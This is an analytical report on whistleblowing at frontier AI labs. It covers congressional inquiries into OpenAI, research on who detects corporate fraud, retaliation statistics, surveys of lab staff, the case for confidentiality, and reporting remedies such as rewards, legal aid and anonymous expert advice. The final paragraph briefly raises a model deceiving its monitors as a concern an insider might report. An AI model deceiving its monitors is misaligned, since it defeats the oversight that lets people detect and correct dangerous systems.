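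| 1 August 2024 | Grassley | Letter | Restrictive agreements and requests to talk to federal authorities | A public response, but no documents, according to his staff |
| 8 August 2024 | Warren and Trahan | Letter | Use of the hotline, discipline, the handbook and exit terms | Not known |
| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Hearing | Former insiders testified about safety and security | No current OpenAI executive testified |
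| January 2025 | Khanna | Public call for an investigation | Balaji's death | Authorities stood by their finding of suicide |
| January 2025 | Senate | Alleged subpoena; none found | – | – |
| 5 November 2025 | Jordan, House Judiciary Committee | Subpoena | None; it concerned foreign speech rules | Not known |
| 12 June 2026 | 42 state attorneys general | Subpoena | None reported; it concerned consumer protection and safety policies | Not known |
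| 10 August 2026 | Casar and dozens of other members | Letter | None reported; it concerned the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI replied on 31 August; Casar called the reply insufficient |
| 9 September 2026 | Hawley | Letter opening a subcommittee inquiry | None reported; he cited researchers' warnings | Not known |
| 9 September 2026 | Blumenthal | Letter | None | Not known |
| 29 October 2026 | Casar and 19 other House Democrats | Letter | Why OpenAI fired the three researchers, and whether it had fired others | No reply reported |

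## How well does insider disclosure work, and what does it cost?

Employees expose more corporate fraud than auditors or the SEC do, but they account for less than a fifth of detected cases, and whistleblowing often damages their careers. Most of this evidence comes from finance and other long-regulated industries. The evidence from AI labs is much more limited and comes largely from people who chose to take part.

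### Who detects corporate fraud?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed each one. According to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010), employees detected 17% of the 216 cases, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, detected 14.5%, financial analysts 13.8% and the SEC 6.6%. An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), gave shares of 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators, and 14% each for auditors and the media.

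These figures cover only detected frauds. Nobody knows how many went undetected, so 17% isn't the chance that an employee will report a given fraud.

Dyck and colleagues concluded that detecting fraud "takes a village", and this seems true of AI too. Hugging Face announced the July 2026 breach before OpenAI did, and an independent researcher found signs of earlier probing. Koch and colleagues point out that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. But outsiders can only find incidents that leave traces outside the lab, and the emails in which two employees asked OpenAI's executives for better monitoring left none.

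Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to report fraud. Business Ethics' *Who detects corporate fraud?* (2010) quotes the finding that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing", except where they can claim a reward under the False Claims Act. In sectors where the Act applies, employees revealed 38% of frauds, compared with 18% elsewhere. The 2007 draft found no increase in frivolous suits. This evidence is suggestive rather than experimental, since companies that bill the government, such as healthcare providers, differ from other companies in many ways, some of which could also make fraud easier for staff to spot.

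### What happens to firms and employees

A 2020 George Washington University study analysed nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms that received more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, according to *AI Companies*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI, a Berlin nonprofit that Karl Koch founded to support insiders at AI companies, uses the study to argue that labs would benefit from better reporting systems. That might be right, but the correlation doesn't show that an extra report prevents a fine, because well-run firms may both attract more reports and break fewer laws. It does suggest that a low number of reports shouldn't reassure a lab's board.

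For employees, the best numbers come from the 30 well-known cases that Beri and Baker studied. They give ranges because some cases were unclear.

| Outcome for the whistleblower | Share of 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

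Beri and Baker also cite a study of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

The focus on famous, successful cases could bias these figures in either direction. A company has more reason to punish someone who damaged it, but fame can bring a book deal or a new career. The sample leaves out people whose warnings failed, and they may have lost their jobs without public attention.

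AIWI has assembled a similar collection for AI and big technology companies. It reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. Six of these involve named people, and 16 involve anonymous sources who spoke to journalists. In all six named cases, the company changed something. For example, Jack Poulson's resignation from Google and his public criticism helped end the company's work on a censored search engine for China. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remained unemployed.

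The six successes in AIWI's collection of six cases are better evidence that disclosure can work than of how often it does, because AIWI chose which cases to publish and didn't ask the companies for their side.

### Do lab employees know and trust their channels?

AIWI has also surveyed staff at the frontier labs. Koch described the early results in August 2025 in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview:

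- Of respondents whose companies claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, 55% didn't know it existed.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk.
- None were confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it.
- Over 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

Koch did not say how many people answered, which makes these results hard to use. If 20 people answered the question about policies, the true figure could be anywhere from about 33% to 77% because of sampling error alone. With 200 respondents, the range would be about 48% to 62%.

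Even those ranges assume a random sample, which this survey didn't have. AIWI sent links through its own network, with a separate link for each company, and later invited any insider to respond. People who distrust their employer are probably more likely to answer a whistleblowing group's questions, so the survey may exaggerate distrust. It could also overstate awareness of company policy, since people interested in whistleblowing probably know more about it than their colleagues do. Some of this will also have changed since January 2026, when California began requiring labs to tell certain staff about their rights.

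The comments AIWI collected help explain why staff might not trust a channel they know about. One respondent expected that using it would bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal, and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing, which would give an employee with a complaint about a manager good reason to skip it.

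AIWI has since launched a more careful survey with Coventry University, aimed at staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division. To check that anonymous respondents are genuine, AIWI asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer and looks for contradictory answers. On the survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The inconsistency may just be loose wording, but a nervous employee who noticed it could abandon the survey.

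The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes an interview study of engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily identify problems such as unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. The interviews suggest that teaching staff to recognise risks won't achieve much unless someone is required to listen to them, though they don't show how common the problem is at frontier labs.

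### What carries over from fraud to AI?

Some findings from other industries probably apply to AI labs, including that whistleblowers tend to complain internally first. *Call on AI Companies*, a post about AIWI's campaign for labs to publish their policies, cites SEC data in which three-quarters of award winners had first tried to raise the problem internally. AI researchers have no obvious reason to behave differently, and Daniel Kokotajlo and the two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring all raised their concerns internally first.

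A bigger difference is that skipped safety tests are harder to prove than fraud. An accountant who reports false invoices can hand over the invoices. Investigators can trace the payments, and whoever lost money has a reason to help them. A tester who reports that a lab launched a model without finishing its biological-weapons tests may have only a test plan with some results missing. There is no victim to help investigators if the model is harmless, and even a dangerous model may have no victims until somebody has used it to make a weapon.

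This also makes successes hard to count. Investigators can confirm a warning about fraud by finding the fraud, but when a lab responds to a warning by fixing an unsafe model, the accident doesn't happen, so the person who gave the warning can look like an alarmist.

Fraud is also illegal by definition, but an AI risk can be serious and still lawful. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the failure to cover such risks as the most important gap in California's general whistleblower statute.

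Speed also matters. Most of the wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's sample was ongoing, and where they could establish an end date, it had typically lasted about three years. A report in the second year of a fraud can still save investors a lot of money. But a lab can train and release several models in three years, so a report that takes a year to investigate may concern a model that is no longer in use.

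Complaints about training data resemble fraud complaints much more than complaints about testing do. Pirated books leave copies on a server, their authors are identifiable victims, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement shows that the authors' losses can be measured in money. The research on fraud is therefore probably a better guide to what would happen to a data engineer who spoke out than to a safety tester who did. Even among safety complaints, an email in which an executive refuses to add monitoring is more like the evidence in a fraud case than a forecast of human extinction is.

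### The case for confidentiality

Labs have stronger reasons for secrecy than most companies. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it gets the model without paying to train it. A thief, possibly a hostile government, could retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the lab couldn't recall the file. Few whistleblowers would want to leak weights, but documents about a lab's security could help someone else steal them. Training methods are even harder to protect, because a short description of a new technique could save a competitor months of work.

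Every outside recipient adds to the security risk, even an honest one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites research that found 247 security incidents at listed companies between 2000 and 2020 that originated with a third party. A journalist or a small nonprofit is unlikely to protect documents as well as a frontier lab does.

Safety findings can be dangerous to disclose. The most convincing evidence that a model will help make a pathogen is a transcript of it doing so, which is also the evidence that would be most useful to a terrorist.

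Leaks could also make lab employees less candid with each other. Safety work depends on people writing down their doubts, including doubts that turn out to be wrong. If researchers expect their messages to appear in a newspaper, they may stop writing down their doubts, and managers may stop inviting sceptics to meetings. Decisions would then get worse, and later investigators would find fewer records.

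Insiders can also be mistaken. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, mentioned a former OpenAI employee who often couldn't tell the person next to him what he was working on. Someone in that position might see an alarming test result without knowing that another team had already dealt with the cause. Half of AIWI's respondents doubted their ability to judge a risk, and they would know better than outsiders how partial their view is. A false alarm can delay a useful product, harm innocent colleagues and make people less willing to listen to the next warning.

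Finally, some insiders have other interests. The whistleblower seemed to have a grudge in at least a third of Beri and Baker's cases, and had been complicit in the wrongdoing in 20% to 33% of them. AI researchers often move between competing labs, and may own shares in one while criticising another.

These concerns deserve attention, but most of them are about how much to reveal and to whom. They don't justify hiding the fact that a lab skipped a test, which an employee can report without disclosing the model's weights or a recipe for a pathogen. A grudge doesn't make a report false. At least 87% of the people in the same sample also had a moral motive, and a good investigator would check the evidence whatever the motive was.

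### Ways to report without publishing

Sending reports to a designated person inside the company is an obvious compromise because it keeps secrets protected. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company listed only human resources and direct disclosure to an official authority as ways to report, while another also listed board members, compliance officers, lawyers and an independent third party. Human resources staff may not understand a report about a model that hides its reasoning. Lawyers would understand the legal risk, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the report led to a dispute.

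Officials with security clearances could examine material that a lab can't show a journalist. Governments already protect nuclear and military secrets, so labs can't easily argue that no official can be trusted with theirs. Expertise and staffing are harder problems. The SEC's whistleblower programme received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and critics say it has only 30 to 50 people to sift them, or roughly 500 to 830 tips each. An AI office would receive fewer tips, but each could take weeks to investigate.

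The government may also have its own interests. AIWI's cases include a dispute in early 2026 in which the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract. An engineer who objected to that request would gain little from reporting it to the Pentagon.

Outside auditors can bring technical skill, and labs can limit the risk of leaks by vetting them, logging every file they open and making them read sensitive documents in a secure room. *Third-party compliance reviews* notes that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Other employees may censor themselves because they know their employer is watching. A compliance review checks only whether a lab follows its own safety framework, which may commit it to little. Koch observed on the podcast that an evaluator who upsets OpenAI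 might not get access next time.

Anonymity offers less protection when the evidence is specific. If only six people saw a test result, anyone who quotes it in a report is one of six possible sources. Koch estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to notice the most serious problems. AIWI says that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages, and used it to work out who could have known the details in leaked articles. Leaving out details makes the author safer but the report less convincing. In Beri and Baker's sample, only four people sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it.

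### Rewards, legal help and advice

The SEC pays successful whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalty that results from their tip. Its programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to Beri and Baker, who recommend a similar programme for AI. A review of experiments they cite found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but found conflicting evidence on whether money weakens people's moral reasons for speaking up.

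Critics worry that rewards will attract false reports. Beri and Baker answer that false reports do little harm to compliance as long as the agency rejects them, because companies that obey the law then have nothing to fear. This is a fair reply, but it depends on the agency having enough staff. The SEC gave awards to only 47 people in the 2024 fiscal year, about one for every 530 tips it received that year, although many of those awards would have been for earlier tips.

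The harder problem for AI is that penalties can be too small to fund a large enough award, as in California, which limits them to $1 million. At the SEC's award rates of 10% to 30%, matching the roughly $2 million in equity that Kokotajlo risked would require a penalty of about $6.7 million to $20 million. If the dangerous practice is legal, there is no penalty to share. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for a confirmed warning, but it would have to decide how to confirm a danger that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

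Legal help is useful even without a reward, because the order in which people do things can determine what protection they get. Koch described a Google employee who lost their job after raising concerns about research misconduct. The employee had used the word "fraud" in an internal email, which later helped them claim whistleblower protection, and a friend happened to know a suitable lawyer. Google failed to get the case dismissed and then settled. A lawyer could have helped the employee plan for this from the start, so that they relied less on luck.

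Groups such as The Signals Network, Psst.org and the Government Accountability Project can provide free legal advice, and AIWI can sometimes help find money for a court case. At least half of the six named people in AIWI's collection had legal support. This sample is too small to show whether the support improved their chances, and Krupski's case shows that winning in court doesn't necessarily restore a career. A legal fund also can't create rights that the law doesn't provide, so if a tester wants to tell a newspaper about a danger that breaks no law, a good lawyer may mostly explain how much the tester could lose.

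Independent advice could help earlier, when an employee isn't sure there is anything to report. Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022 and thought the testing programme was too small and the safety measures ineffective. He asked friends for advice, took his concerns to the board and, by his account, lost his place in the programme as a result. He now donates to AIWI, partly because he would have liked its help at the time.

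AIWI's advice service, Third Opinion, lets an insider ask independent experts a question without giving a name or employer. *Launching Third Opinion* explains that the insider writes the question without confidential information and helps choose the experts, and that AIWI passes messages between them. AIWI deletes the conversation within 21 days after the case ends, but warns that a court could force it to hand over anything it still has.

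This is probably the cheapest of the three remedies, and it directly addresses the uncertainty that half of AIWI's respondents reported. It can also protect labs, since an employee who learns that a practice is normal has less reason to leak it. Its results are hard to measure because a good outcome may be that nobody makes a report. The ban on confidential information also limits the experts. They could tell a tester whether labs usually finish a certain kind of test before launch, but they couldn't judge whether a model had deceived its monitors without seeing the transcript.
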